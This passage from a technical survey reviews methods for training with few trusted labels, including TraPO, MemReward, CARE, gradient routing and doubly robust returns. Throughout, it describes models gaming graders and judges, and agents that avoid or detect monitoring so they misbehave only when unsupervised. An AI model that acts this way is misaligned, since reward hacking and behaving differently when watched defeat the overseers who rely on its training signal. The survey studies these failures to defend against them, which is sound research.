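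It is surprising that 1 percent was nearly enough, given that true rewards on 20 percent of responses failed to stop the copying in Wang's arithmetic experiment. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the known answers anchor the grader's idea of correctness. Using the logarithm of the grader's probability as the reward may also have helped. As an invented example, suppose that without the answer, the grader gives "Yes" a probability of 0.99 for an exploit and 0.95 for honest, correct work. With the answer, it gives the exploit 0.01 and the honest work 0.99. If the reward were the probability itself, then by the threshold formula for simple substitution, the exploit would earn a higher average reward than honest work until the grader saw the answer on about 4 percent of problems. With the logarithm, the threshold is about 0.9 percent, because the logarithm penalises a confident "No" far more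 than a slightly less confident "Yes".

Rentschler and Roberts also skipped GRPO's usual step of dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation, so these rare penalties kept their full size. Their experiments did not test either explanation. The same approach might need many more labels with a different reward or training algorithm.

The researchers found another exploit that answer keys can't reveal. During training, they put the correct answer in the model's prompt, and at test time they replaced it with a random one. A model trained with answer keys had learned to justify whatever answer it was given, since that answer was always right in training. Basing the reward on the model's own verdict of correctness had the same result. But when the grader judged whether the solution led logically from the question to an answer, the model largely ignored the random answers and got more than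 80 percent of the problems right. A self-generated reward can therefore be a useful addition to true labels when the labels cover only part of what designers want.

The addition can also reduce accuracy. On reading questions, adding the model's verdict on whether its answer followed from the given text raised the model's score from 61.8 to 70.4 percent on a separate test of faithfulness to a text. But its average accuracy on the kinds of question it trained on fell from 62.1 to 57.0 percent.

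### Choosing which majority answers to trust

Majority voting needs no grader. *TraPO* shows that simply using majority-vote rewards for questions without an answer key adds very little. Its method instead uses the labelled questions to decide which majority answers are worth training on.

The method follows how performance on each question changes during training:

1. In each pass through the data, the model writes a group of responses to every question. For a labelled question, its pass rate is the share of responses that match the key. For an unlabelled question, it is the share that match the majority answer.
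2. Each question's pass rates so far form a learning curve, T = [P₁, P₂, …, P_t].
3. During a warm-up period, only the labelled questions change the policy, but the method records curves for all of them.
4. The method averages the curves of the labelled questions and measures how closely each unlabelled curve matches that average.
5. It selects the unlabelled questions with the best matches, along with any whose match exceeds a fixed threshold. Their curves then join the average.
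6. The policy trains on the labelled questions with true rewards and on the selected questions with majority-vote rewards. Steps 4 to 6 repeat as training continues.

The measure in step 4 is cosine similarity, which compares the shapes of two curves and ignores their overall height:

similarity = (T_u · T̄) / (‖T_u‖ ‖T̄‖),

where T_u is the unlabelled curve and T̄ is the average. Suppose the average pass rate on labelled questions goes from 0.2 to 0.4 to 0.6. An unlabelled question with pass rates of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 has a similarity of 1. One on which the model agreed with itself 90 percent of the time from the start scores 0.93, and one that falls from 0.9 to 0.6 to 0.3 scores 0.71. The method therefore favours questions on which agreement grows as the model learns, over those on which it was confident all along.

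The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The mathematics score is an average over six tests, and the last column averages three tests in other subjects:

| Training method | Questions with keys | Questions without keys | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence reward | 0 | 45,000 | 38.3% | 48.4% |
| Keys only | 1,000 | 0 | 39.4% | 52.1% |
| Keys plus majority vote | 1,000 | 3,000 | 39.2% | 50.2% |
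| Keys plus confidence reward | 1,000 | 3,000 | 40.0% | 45.6% |
| *TraPO* | 1,000 | 3,000 | 42.6% | 56.1% |
| Keys only | 4,000 | 0 | 43.1% | 56.7% |
| *TraPO* | 4,000 | 12,000 | 45.6% | 59.7% |
| Keys only | 45,000 | 0 | 45.5% | 57.3% |

With 1,000 answer keys, selecting questions raised the mathematics score by 3.2 points over training on the keys alone, while using every majority answer slightly lowered it. With 4,000 keys, the method matched training on 45,000. However, without the method, going from 4,000 keys to 45,000 raised the score by only 2.4 points.

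Selection mattered more when the unlabelled questions came from other subjects. With 1,000 labelled mathematics questions and 1,000 unlabelled questions from elsewhere, adding majority voting without selection scored 35.2 percent in mathematics and 45.8 percent in other subjects. *TraPO* reached 41.0 and 56.9 percent, about a point below training with answer keys for all 2,000 questions. A Llama model also kept improving with *TraPO*, but collapsed within tens of steps when trained without labels.

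These results are good evidence that learning curves help identify reliable majority answers. But those answers are never checked against labels, so if agreement on a wrong answer grows at the same pace as accuracy on the labelled questions, the wrong answer gets a perfect similarity score and the policy trains on it. *TraPO* also proves an upper bound on the policy's error that falls as the curves match more closely and the votes become more unanimous. But one term in the bound covers differences between the labelled and unlabelled questions, which designers can't measure without more labels.

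### Spreading rewards between similar questions

Luo and colleagues predict a separate reward for each unlabelled response, instead of accepting or rejecting a whole question. Their method, *MemReward*, links responses to similar labelled examples:

1. Before reinforcement learning, the initial model answers the labelled questions, and the keys show which responses are right.
2. Each question, each piece of reasoning and each final answer becomes a point in a graph. Links join a question to its responses' reasoning, the reasoning to its final answer, and each question to the seven most similar labelled questions.
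3. A graph neural network, which passes information along these links, learns to predict whether a response is right.
4. During reinforcement learning, each unlabelled question joins the graph through its seven nearest labelled neighbours. The network scores the new responses, and those above 0.5 get a reward of 1.
5. The policy trains on these predicted rewards and on true rewards for the labelled questions.

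The network does more than copy labels from neighbouring questions. In one case, each neighbouring question had between zero and five right responses out of eight, and the network still separated the new question's five right responses from its three wrong ones.

With 20 percent of questions labelled, the average scores over ten tests were as follows:

| Reward on the other 80 percent of questions | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 3-billion-parameter model |
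|---|---|---|
| None, questions discarded | 62.7 | 75.7 |
| A fine-tuned language model's prediction | 63.3 | 75.7 |
| A vote among similar labelled questions | 64.5 | 76.0 |
| Labels spread by fixed similarity weights | not tested | 76.0 |
| The policy's own most confident judgements | not tested | 72.6 |
| Graph network's prediction | 68.1 | 77.0 |
| True reward | 70.5 | 79.1 |

With *MemReward*, the larger model reached 97.3 percent of fully labelled performance, a modest gain over the 95.6 percent it reached with the labelled questions alone (first row). *MemReward* closed about 39 percent of the remaining gap for the larger model and 69 percent for the smaller one. Raising the label rate to 70 percent brought the larger model to 78.6.

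The self-generated reward, which trained the policy on its own most confident judgements, did worst. It lowered the larger model's score by about 3 points compared with ignoring the unlabelled questions, even though 20 percent of questions had true rewards. The graph network learned from answer keys instead of the policy's confidence, and it stayed frozen during reinforcement learning, so the policy couldn't gradually change the network's criteria.

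A frozen predictor can still have flaws that the policy could exploit. On validation questions, about 28 percent of the responses that the predictor marked as right were wrong. Its accuracy stayed between 75 and 77 percent over 410 training steps, which is reassuring, but a few exploits that earn high rewards might not change that average. Luo and colleagues tested random errors in the predicted rewards and left systematic errors and exploitation by the policy for future work. Their results support using the method to save labels when the predictor's errors are hard to exploit.

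### When exploitation persists despite the labels

Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, give the clearest example of labels falling short. In distillation, a small "student" model learns from a larger one. Here the larger model judges the student's responses to unlabelled questions, while answer keys supply the reward on labelled ones. The judge replies "Yes" or "No" to whether a response is correct. For school mathematics, its reward is

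p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No)),

or zero if this comes to less than 0.35. The students solved the problems by writing short Python programs, which the judge read without running.

Labels usually made training more stable. On SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, two students trained on unlabelled questions, once with each of two automatic graders. Three of the four runs collapsed. When the students also trained on about 3,000 labelled questions, no runs collapsed, and accuracy was between 41.8 and 47.0 percent. Training on the labelled questions alone gave 40.1 and 41.4 percent.

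Combining the two sources of reward also worked better than using either alone on competition mathematics. A student model with 0.6 billion parameters trained on 919 labelled problems and about 14,000 unlabelled ones. With both sources, it scored 16.7 percent on the 2024 AIME, an American competition, compared with 10.7 percent with labels alone and 15.5 percent with the judge alone. The three methods ranked in the same order on the 2025 and 2026 competitions.

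But the students sometimes exploited the judge by writing no program or by returning a number without any working. The judge scored either much higher than a sensible program with a mistake. Shen and colleagues report that this occasionally persisted on the unlabelled questions while rewards on the labelled ones looked reasonable. It could slow training drastically or make the model collapse.

One reason may be that weak students earn little labelled reward in the first place. CodeGen-350M, one of the students affected, solved only about 27 percent of GSM8K problems after training on labels alone. The labelled reward was 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for a program that ran but gave a wrong answer, and 0 for one that failed. Without exploiting the judge, this student therefore earned at most about 0.34 on average. If labelled and unlabelled questions have equal weight, an exploit that earns 0.4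 more from the judge increases the total reward even if it forfeits the whole labelled reward. Labels would be a much stronger deterrent for a student that usually gets the right answer.

The labelled and unlabelled questions also came from different datasets. A student that can tell them apart could learn to behave well only on the labelled ones, like the robot inspected only on Fridays, and giving the labels more weight would not prevent this.

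Shen and colleagues tried changing the prompt to ask for full reasoning and giving no judge reward to programs shorter than four lines. These fixes sometimes left the student with zero reward on everything, which caused another collapse. They also reduced performance in runs where the student had not been exploiting the judge.

### Using clean data to restrict the updates

Trusted data can also limit how the policy changes, without contributing to the reward. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, begin with a small number of supervised training steps on clean data. They find the main directions in which these steps change the model's weights. During reinforcement learning, they then keep only the part of each update that lies along those directions:

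G′ = U Λ Uᵀ G.

G is the original update, the columns of U are the trusted directions, and Λ gives more weight to the directions that mattered most in the clean steps.

A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on mathematics problems whose prompts contained a loophole. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the proxy reward rose to nearly 0.9 within about 50 steps. The true reward, measured on prompts without the loophole, fell from a peak of about 0.51 to zero after two passes through the data. With the restricted updates, the true reward was still between 0.51 and 0.53 at that point.

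The restriction mostly delayed exploitation. A policy limited to one trusted direction did not fully exploit the loophole within 400 steps, but with five or ten directions the delay lasted only about 200 steps. The true reward came from prompts without the loophole, so it shows only that the model could still solve the problems, not that it solved them honestly when a shortcut was available. The clean data fix the directions before reinforcement learning starts, so they can't show that an exploit along one of those directions is wrong.

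### What the labels do in each method

The methods use trusted labels in different places, and their experiments put very different amounts of pressure on the proxy:

| Method | What the trusted data do | Share of questions labelled | Exploitation in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentschler and Roberts | Show the grader the right answer | 1% or 10% | The model learned to persuade the grader; labels largely prevented this |
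| *TraPO* | Supply true rewards and select unlabelled questions | 25% or 50% | No specific exploit tested; a Llama model collapsed without labels |
| Luo and colleagues | Supply true rewards and train the reward predictor | 20% to 70% | Random errors only |
| Shen and colleagues | Supply true rewards alongside the judge's | About 1% to 44% | Missing programs, which sometimes persisted despite labels |
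| Deng and colleagues | Restrict the direction of updates | A short warm-up on clean data | A loophole in the prompt; restriction delayed its use |

The self-grading experiment is the strongest evidence here that very few labels can stop an exploit, because the model discovered the exploit itself and the unlabelled runs provide a comparison. But the conditions were favourable, since the model could already solve most of the problems honestly and a grader that sees the right number can easily spot a wrong one. The students that exploited the judge were much weaker, so they had less to gain from honest work.

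The share of questions with answer keys is therefore a poor guide to safety by itself, because it also matters which questions have them. If the keys cover only mathematics, they can't show how often the majority answer is wrong in medicine.

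## Choosing which episodes to label, and when

Designers who can't label every episode have to decide how many to label and which ones. A label usually costs far more than running another episode, so it can be worth running many extra episodes to save a few labels.

### The labelling budget

Christiano suggested scoring a training run by its cost. A run with N episodes and F labels costs

N + 1000F,

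which makes one label as expensive as 1,000 episodes. An ordinary run that labels all of its 5,000 episodes costs 5,005,000. A run that takes twice as many episodes but needs only 50 labels costs 60,000, about 83 times less. Labels still make up five-sixths of the smaller bill, so it would pay to run another 10,000 episodes if that saved more than ten labels.

The ratio of 1,000 is only illustrative. Wang assigns a separate cost to each episode and each kind of evidence, and also counts the cost of the labels used to build the proxy. This can change which method looks least costly. With Christiano's costs, labelling every response in Wang's arithmetic experiment would cost about 25.6 million units. The recalibrated doubly robust method would cost 5.4 million, and discarding the unlabelled responses at a 5 percent label rate would cost 1.3 million, with nearly the same final accuracy.

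What a label reveals also matters. Wang studied tasks in which success depends on a combination of hidden events, so the outcome alone gives no information about any single event. With four such events, learning from verified outcomes cost 87 times as much as learning from audits of the events themselves. The learner still needed some verified outcomes, because audits can't show which combinations count as success.

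Developers may not adopt a safer training method if it is much slower than ordinary reinforcement learning. In an online exchange about evaluators that take more computation to run than the policy they judge, Christiano suggested as a rule of thumb that an evaluator needing ten times as much computation must judge fewer than one in ten of the policy's attempts. The other participant asked whether training on so few evaluations could compete. An agent might have to spend much of its computation predicting the evaluator, leaving less for finding good actions. Christiano thought that even a tenfold slowdown could be a small loss compared with giving up reinforcement learning.

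The rule keeps the cost of evaluation below the cost of running the policy. If an evaluation costs k times as much as an episode, labelling a fraction ρ of episodes multiplies the average cost per episode by 1 + kρ. With k = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the cost doubles. A label rate of 5 percent satisfies the rule only if an evaluation costs less than 20 times as much as an episode. At Christiano's ratio of 1,000, that rate would make training 51 times as expensive. Most of the language-model experiments so far used rates of 5 percent or more, so they don't resolve the objection for very expensive labels.

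An early experiment came much closer to balancing the two costs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on simulated robots and Atari games with human feedback on less than 1 percent of the agents' interactions. For an Atari game, they estimated about $25 for computing and $36 for 5,000 labels, at the US minimum wage. The labellers had no special expertise and needed only a few seconds per label.

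### What a label is worth

The simplest policy is to label episodes at random. This requires no knowledge of where the proxy is wrong, but most of the labels go to common behaviour. If an agent does something unusual in 1 percent of episodes, there is a 61 percent chance that 50 random labels will miss it. An agent that requests its own labels could start with the unusual episodes.

An agent should request labels where they could change what it does, which is not always where it is most uncertain. Suppose a cleaning robot has a method that earns a reward of 0.6 per episode and is considering another that earns either 0.9 or 0.2, with equal probability. The new method averages 0.55, so without a label the robot should keep the old one. One labelled trial would show which reward the new method earns. Half the time the robot would switch and gain 0.3 per episode, so over 100 episodes the label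 adds about 15 to the expected total reward. If the new method could earn only 0.5 or 0.2, the label would be worthless, because the robot would keep the old method either way.

Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that pay a fixed cost c each time they observe a reward. They define the value of a piece of reward information as

VOI = E[V(π_informed) − V(π_ignorant)],

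where V is a policy's expected return and the two policies are the ones the agent would choose with and without the information. An agent should buy a label if its value is greater than c.

The agent should therefore never request labels for situations it can't avoid. Every game of chess begins from the same position, so knowing the reward of that position couldn't improve any move. The agent can also learn how its environment works without requesting labels, and sometimes it should do this first to find out which rewards are worth knowing.

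An agent that calculates the value of labels one at a time may stop asking for them too early. A single label often isn't enough to change a decision, so the agent may conclude that the next one is worthless, even though ten together would have changed its choice. Krueger and colleagues therefore estimate how many labels it would take for the second-best option to overtake the best. The agent keeps requesting labels as long as that many would cost less than a set multiple of what it expects to lose by committing now. This rule never quite beat the best alternative in their tests, but it was more reliable across different label costs.

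*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies similar reasoning to an assistant that can ask its user questions. A question's value is the expected reward of acting after the answer, minus a penalty for asking and a penalty for the burden on the user of answering. The calculation assumes that the assistant acts immediately after one answer, so it could undervalue questions that are useful only in combination.

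Learning is harder when each reward label carries a penalty, even if the agent chooses well. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent loses little by trying an option that is only slightly worse than the best. Here it loses the same amount for each label, however close the options are. For a choice among fixed options, the worst-case loss over n rounds grows in proportion to n^(2/3) instead of n^(1/2). Ignoring constant factors, that is 464 instead of 100 over 10,000 rounds.

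Krueger and colleagues ran only small experiments and caution against treating them as a rigorous evaluation. In a corridor that ended in a fork, estimating the value of each label worked better than requesting a fixed number for every state, because the agent learned not to request labels along the corridor it had to pass through anyway. The same estimates led the agent to request too many labels in a corridor without a fork.

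Larger problems need a cheaper way to find useful labels. Chaudhari and Thomas (2025), in *Which Rewards Matter?*, ask which steps in a fixed log of behaviour designers should label, and find that good choices can produce near-optimal policies with far fewer labels. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* then works out which uncertainty matters when a reward model fills in the missing rewards. In a simplified class of environments, the learned policy falls short of the best policy by at most

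Γ + (2α/(1 − γ)) √E[σ(s, a)²].

Here σ is the reward model's uncertainty about an action in a state, and the average covers only the states and actions that the best policy visits. The number α sets how cautious the reward model is, γ discounts later rewards, and Γ reflects the limits of the log, which labelling can't change.

Uncertainty away from the best route can be ignored because the reward model is deliberately pessimistic. It subtracts ασ from each prediction, so its predictions, like the zero rewards that Yu and colleagues used, are very unlikely to be too high. The main danger is then that the model undervalues the best route. With an ordinary reward model, designers would also need labels away from that route, wherever an overestimate might attract the policy.

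Nobody knows the best policy's route in advance, so the paper's method, SURE, approximates it. It trains a policy on the current reward model and picks out the states with the highest value under that policy. It then labels a step that is uncertain and likely to lead to one of those states, updates the reward model, and repeats. In the experiments, SURE nearly matched training with every label while using only a few. But the log was fixed, so the experiments could not test whether the labels would keep up with a policy that was finding new exploits.

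### Unequal label rates

Designers can label some kinds of episode more often than others without biasing the doubly robust return, as long as they divide each correction by that episode's own chance of receiving a label. Suppose group i makes up a share wᵢ of episodes and has a label rate of ρᵢ, and the prediction's typical error there is eᵢ. The average variance that labelling adds to the return is

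Σ wᵢ(1/ρᵢ − 1)eᵢ².

For a given number of labels, the variance is lowest when each group's label rate is proportional to its typical error, as long as no rate has to exceed 1. An error that is the same throughout a group requires few labels, because designers can estimate it and subtract it from the predictions. The labels should go where the remaining error varies most between episodes.

As an invented example, take 10,000 responses and a budget of 500 labels. The proxy is usually accurate on ordinary responses but not on a smaller group that looks suspicious:

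| Group | Responses | Typical error | Labels at equal rates | Labels at the best rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,000 | 0.1 | 450 | 250 |
| Suspicious | 1,000 | 0.9 | 50 | 250 |

The best labelling rates are about 2.8 percent for ordinary responses and 25 percent for suspicious ones. They reduce the average variance from 1.71 to 0.56. If both kinds were labelled at the same rate, the same reduction would take about 1,390 labels.

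The estimate of the success rate will be biased unless each label is divided by the actual rate at which responses in its group were labelled. Suppose 10 percent of responses are suspicious, and that 90 percent of the ordinary responses are right but only 20 percent of the suspicious ones. The policy's true success rate is then 83 percent. If half of the labels come from the suspicious group, a plain average of the labels gives 55 percent. Weighting each label by the number of responses it represents, 36 for an ordinary response and 4 for a suspicious one, gives the correct 83 percent.

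Unequal rates work less well when designers misjudge where the errors are. If an exploit looks like an ordinary response, its chance of receiving a label falls from 5 percent to 2.8 percent. An error of 0.9 then adds a variance of about 28 to the exploit's return, compared with 15 at equal rates. The return is still correct on average, but the policy may take longer to learn that the exploit is bad. If designers set the label rate for ordinary responses to zero, no weighting can correct the reward for such an exploit.

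### Why labelling has to continue

Krueger and colleagues show that an agent choosing among fixed options should request all its labels at the start and none afterwards. If a label isn't worth requesting now, it won't be worth requesting later, because the agent will have learned nothing new and will have less time left to use the information. But this argument depends on the options staying the same. Training a policy keeps producing new behaviour, and a reward model that was accurate on the old behaviour may be wrong about the new.

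The 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues are the classic demonstration. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A reward model r̂ learned from these choices by treating the probability that a person prefers clip 1 as

exp(Σ r̂₁) / (exp(Σ r̂₁) + exp(Σ r̂₂)),

where each sum is the predicted reward over one clip. While people kept comparing new clips, the policy trained on the predicted reward and the reward model trained on the growing set of comparisons.

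With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robot tasks. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. The method could also teach behaviour that nobody had written a reward for. One simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

When Christiano and colleagues instead collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the agents performed poorly. In *Pong*, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and they repeated the same volley endlessly. The comparisons in this test came from the game's real score, so human error did not cause the failure. The reward model had learned only part of the true reward from the early comparisons, and the policy maximised that part.

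In the successful runs, the labelling rate fell in inverse proportion to the time spent training, so each doubling of the training time added roughly the same number of labels. The frequent early labels gave the reward model a good start, and the later ones let it adjust to new behaviour. The labellers' working hours could also affect training, as when one simulated robot learned unevenly because a contractor had departed from the usual schedule.

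Choosing the right comparisons proved harder than choosing when to collect them. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models and asked people to compare the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most. On some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. They called disagreement a crude measure and thought it better to estimate the value of the information each comparison would provide, as Krueger and colleagues had proposed.

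Language models need fresh labels for the same reason, as Ye and Benton found in their story-writing experiment. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) followed the process more closely in Qwen3 models trained on mathematics with majority-vote rewards. Performance rose and then collapsed. The majority answers had steadily become less accurate before the collapse, and leaving out the wrong ones stabilised training.

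They then let the learner obtain answer keys for some of the questions in every training round. Keys for randomly chosen questions did not prevent the collapse. Random labels on 5 percent of responses were enough in Wang's arithmetic experiment, but the doubly robust return there also used each label to correct for the unlabelled responses. Here a key corrected only the question it belonged to, and the policy continued to train on the wrong majority answers to the other questions.

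Wang, Lu and colleagues found that some wrong majority answers do more harm than others. GRPO's normalised rewards, called advantages, determine how strongly training encourages or discourages each response. Let A be the list of advantages calculated from the answer key and Ã the list calculated from the majority answer. The value of a key is then the distance between them:

‖A − Ã‖.

Suppose five of eight responses share a wrong answer and the other three are right. Using the key reverses every advantage, and the distance is about 5.7. If the other three are also wrong, using the key sets every advantage to zero, and the distance is about 2.8. In both cases the key stops the policy from learning the wrong answer, and in the first it also teaches the policy the right one. If the majority answer is already right, the distance is zero and the key is not needed.

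Buying the keys with the largest distances gave the best results of the selection rules they compared, but nobody can calculate the distance without already having the key. Their practical method, CARE, trains two small classifiers to estimate it from features such as response length and how the answers are distributed:

1. The first classifier estimates how likely each majority answer is to be right. The most reliable ones supply rewards without a key.
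2. For the remaining questions, the second classifier predicts how much the key would change the advantages.
3. The learner obtains keys for the questions with the highest predictions and discards the rest.
4. The policy trains on both kinds of reward, and the new keys help to train the classifiers for the next round.

With keys for 20 percent of questions, CARE consistently beat majority voting on mathematics and logic, and came substantially closer to the results of training with every key. This is good evidence for choosing again which questions to label as the policy changes. But the method requests keys only for questions whose majority answer the first classifier rates as unreliable. If the policy finds a kind of wrong answer that the classifier rates as reliable, step 3 never checks it, so the keys provide no direct evidence of the classifier's mistake.

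### When an agent can avoid its own labels

The risk is greater if the agent's own actions determine whether it receives a label. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) describes this situation by adding a "monitor" to the usual model of reinforcement learning. The monitor has its own states, such as whether a household robot's owner is at home, and determines whether the agent sees its reward. It does not affect the reward itself, so spilling water still lowers the robot's reward when the owner is out.

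In one test, an agent crossed a small grid to reach a goal that gave a reward of 1. Some cells carried a penalty of 10. The agent could turn on monitoring to see its rewards, which subtracted 0.2 per step. The best policy was to avoid the penalty cells and never turn on monitoring. An agent that treated unseen rewards as zero learned to turn monitoring on when it reached the goal but leave it off when it walked over the penalty cells, so it counted those penalties as zero.

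Predicting the unseen rewards solved this problem, as it did for the plant-watering robot. The reward model's predictions didn't depend on whether monitoring was on, so a penalty the agent had seen once still counted when monitoring was off. But the agent has to see the penalty at least once. The proof that this method finds the best policy assumes that the agent keeps observing every reward and that the monitor never reports a false one.

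*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm for agents that may never be able to observe some rewards. An agent that is optimistic about unseen rewards would keep trying to observe them forever, while one that assumes the worst might avoid rewards that are merely hard to observe. The algorithm therefore has the agent spend part of its time seeking out unseen rewards, whether or not they look promising, and the rest trying to earn reward while assuming the worst about any it still hasn't seen. The paper proves a limit on how much experience the algorithm needs, even if some rewards always stay hidden. On about four dozen small test problems, the algorithm learned faster than an earlier one.

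A language model can produce far too many different responses for an agent to observe the reward of each. Designers can instead take the final decision about labels away from the policy:

- Every episode has at least some minimum chance of receiving a label.
- A computer draws the labels at random after the episode ends.
- The policy or a classifier can raise an episode's chance of a label, but never lower it below the minimum.
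- The training reward divides each correction by the chance that the episode actually had.

Under these rules, a policy that moves its mistakes into rarely labelled episodes gains nothing on average, though training may take longer to correct them. The delay depends on the minimum chance of labelling an episode. If that minimum is 1 percent, designers have a 95 percent chance of labelling an exploit at least once in its first 300 appearances, compared with 26 percent if the minimum is 0.1 percent.

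Rules that label only the highest-ranked episodes do not meet these conditions, because the other episodes have no chance of being labelled. These rules include choosing clips by disagreement, and SURE and CARE as described above. Designers could use such a ranking for most of the labelling budget and choose the remaining labels at random from the other episodes. For example, with a budget of 5 percent, they could label the top-ranked 4 percent of episodes and about one in a hundred of the others. Each random label would then have a weight of about 100 in the doubly robust return, so a single surprising label could cause a very large update. A higher minimum chance of being labelled would make training steadier but leave fewer labels for the episodes that look most useful.

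## Preventing different behaviour in labelled and unlabelled episodes

A minimum chance of receiving a label deters a policy only if the policy cannot tell, while acting, which episodes will be labelled. If it can tell, deterrence depends on the chance of a label given everything the policy observes. That chance may be zero for most episodes, as it was for the cleaning robot inspected only on Fridays.

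In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) compare this problem to the car emissions scandal, in which some diesel cars behaved differently when they detected an emissions test. They built a test called the absent supervisor, in which an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal and a shortcut carries a penalty only if a supervisor is present. The supervisor is present in a random half of the episodes, and the agent can see whether it is there. An agent that maximises its reward will take the shortcut whenever the supervisor is absent. So labelling episodes at random isn't enough if the agent can tell before it acts whether an episode will be labelled.

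### The diamond and the ghost

In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) study the same problem with scarcer labels. Their agent moves on a grid of 25 squares, with a diamond and a ghost in random positions. An episode ends when the agent reaches either of them, or after 32 steps. The true reward is 1 for the diamond, −1 for the ghost and 0 for neither, and each step of delay multiplies it by 0.97.

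At the start of an episode, the diamond and the ghost each receive a flag with a probability equal to the label rate. If the agent ends on a flagged square, the designers learn which of the two it reached. Otherwise they learn only that it reached something. The agent sees everything, including the flags.

Plain training gives a reward of −1 for reaching a flagged ghost and 1 for reaching anything else. This is simple substitution, with "the agent reached something" as the proxy. If the agent could not see the flags, then at a label rate of 1 percent a ghost would be worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 on average and a diamond would be worth 1. The agent would therefore prefer the diamond if both were equally far away. But a diamond one step further away is worth only 0.97, so the agent would still prefer a ghost one step nearer. The label rate would have to be nearly 10 percent before the diamond was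 worth more at every possible distance.

The doubly robust return would solve this if the flags were hidden. With a predicted reward of 1, reaching a flagged ghost earns 1 − 100 × 2 = −199, which brings the average for all ghosts down to −1. Visible flags defeat both kinds of reward:

| What the agent sees | Ghost, plain reward | Ghost, doubly robust return | Diamond, either reward |
|---|---|---|---|
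| No flags | 0.98 | −1 | 1 |
| A flag on the ghost | −1 | −199 | 1 |
| No flag on the ghost, but flags are visible | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The doubly robust average is still correct over all ghosts, but the agent can avoid the flagged ghosts and take the others without losing any reward. Adjusting the rewards can't fix this, because the designers have to give an unflagged ghost the same reward as an unflagged diamond.

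Plain training produced this behaviour. The agent learned to go to an unflagged ghost whenever it was nearer than the diamond. At a label rate of 1 percent, 98 percent of episodes have no flags. The ghost is nearer as often as the diamond, so the true rewards in those episodes should roughly cancel out.

### Discarding the unlabelled episodes

Cloud and colleagues also tried training only on episodes whose outcome they knew. At label rates below 40 percent, the agent never learned to take the shortest route to the diamond, however long it trained. One likely reason is that an episode without flags entered the training data only if the agent reached nothing, so the agent never received a reward for reaching an unflagged diamond.

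Cloud and colleagues also ran a comparison to separate the effect of having few labels from the effect of being able to predict which episodes have them. They let the learner see every outcome, then kept a random share of episodes equal to the label rate. At a rate of 10 percent, this agent eventually learned to go to the diamond almost every time. So labels on 10 percent of episodes were enough when the flags did not predict which episodes counted.

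Discarding can work in an easier setting. In *Parenting* (2019), an agent learned a version of the absent-supervisor task from 50 pieces of feedback, all given while the supervisor was present. When the supervisor was removed, the agent's policy remained optimal in 96 of 100 trials, and in the other four the agent ran into a wall. The agent had never received a reward for misbehaving unsupervised, so it only had to keep behaving the same way when one detail of a familiar grid changed. In the diamond grid, by contrast, the agent had to learn to navigate a new layout each time from a much less representative set of episodes.

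### How gradient routing works

In ordinary training, every episode can change every weight in the network. In gradient routing, designers use labels to decide which weights an episode may change. The network in the diamond grid contained two sub-networks called experts, one for diamonds and one for ghosts. A gate, Γ(s), set the mixture of their outputs in each state s:

Γ(s)E_D(s) + (1 − Γ(s))E_G(s).

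E_D and E_G are the outputs of the diamond and ghost experts, and a final layer turned the mixture into probabilities for the four possible moves. Training worked as follows:

1. The agent earned 1 for reaching either the diamond or the ghost, with or without a flag.
2. If it ended on an unflagged square, the episode updated the whole network as usual.
3. If it ended on a flagged diamond, the episode updated the diamond expert and left the ghost expert unchanged. A flagged ghost did the reverse.
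4. In these labelled episodes, training also pushed the gate towards the expert that matched the label.
5. After training, the designers set Γ to 1 everywhere, which switched off the ghost expert.

The labels never affect the reward, so the agent gains nothing by treating flagged squares differently. It learns to seek ghosts as well as diamonds, but much of the ghost-seeking ends up in a part of the network that the designers can remove.

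Unlabelled episodes update both experts, so it is less obvious why this also works for them. Cloud and colleagues suggest that once an expert has learned something useful from labelled episodes, the network also uses it in similar unlabelled ones, which reduces the need to learn the same thing elsewhere. They call this absorption. The experts did not specialise reliably without routing. With routing but a fixed, equal mixture of the experts, they specialised at first, but this specialisation faded on average.

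At a label rate of 1 percent, the diamond expert outperformed both plain training and discarding. At 5 percent, it did about as well as those methods did with six times as many labels. Even that comparison overstates how well the other methods did, because the test episodes had flags at the same rate as the training episodes, and the agents behaved well on flagged squares anyway. Much of the improvement at high label rates came from having more of these squares in the test.

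Removing the ghost expert stopped the agent from seeking ghosts but did not teach it to avoid them. If a ghost lay on the shortest path to the diamond, the agent walked into it. This kept its highest return about 0.2 below that of the agent trained on a random share of all outcomes.

In a larger system, the parts of the network behind good and bad behaviour may be harder to separate. Cloud and colleagues point out that a security researcher and a malicious hacker need many of the same skills, so removing the skills behind the bad behaviour would also damage the good. Designers could try to isolate and remove only the tendency to misuse those skills. But the rest of the network would then have to act in situations that the removed part used to handle, and nothing guarantees that it would act sensibly.

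### Stopping before the agent learns to use the flags

In the LessWrong post *Interpreting Gradient Routing's Scalable Oversight Experiment*, makataomu and colleagues found that a much simpler method does nearly as well in this grid. When they repeated the plain training, performance rose to a peak, then fell as the agent learned to exploit the missing labels. So they kept some labelled episodes out of training, measured the policy's return on them at intervals, and selected the version with the highest return.

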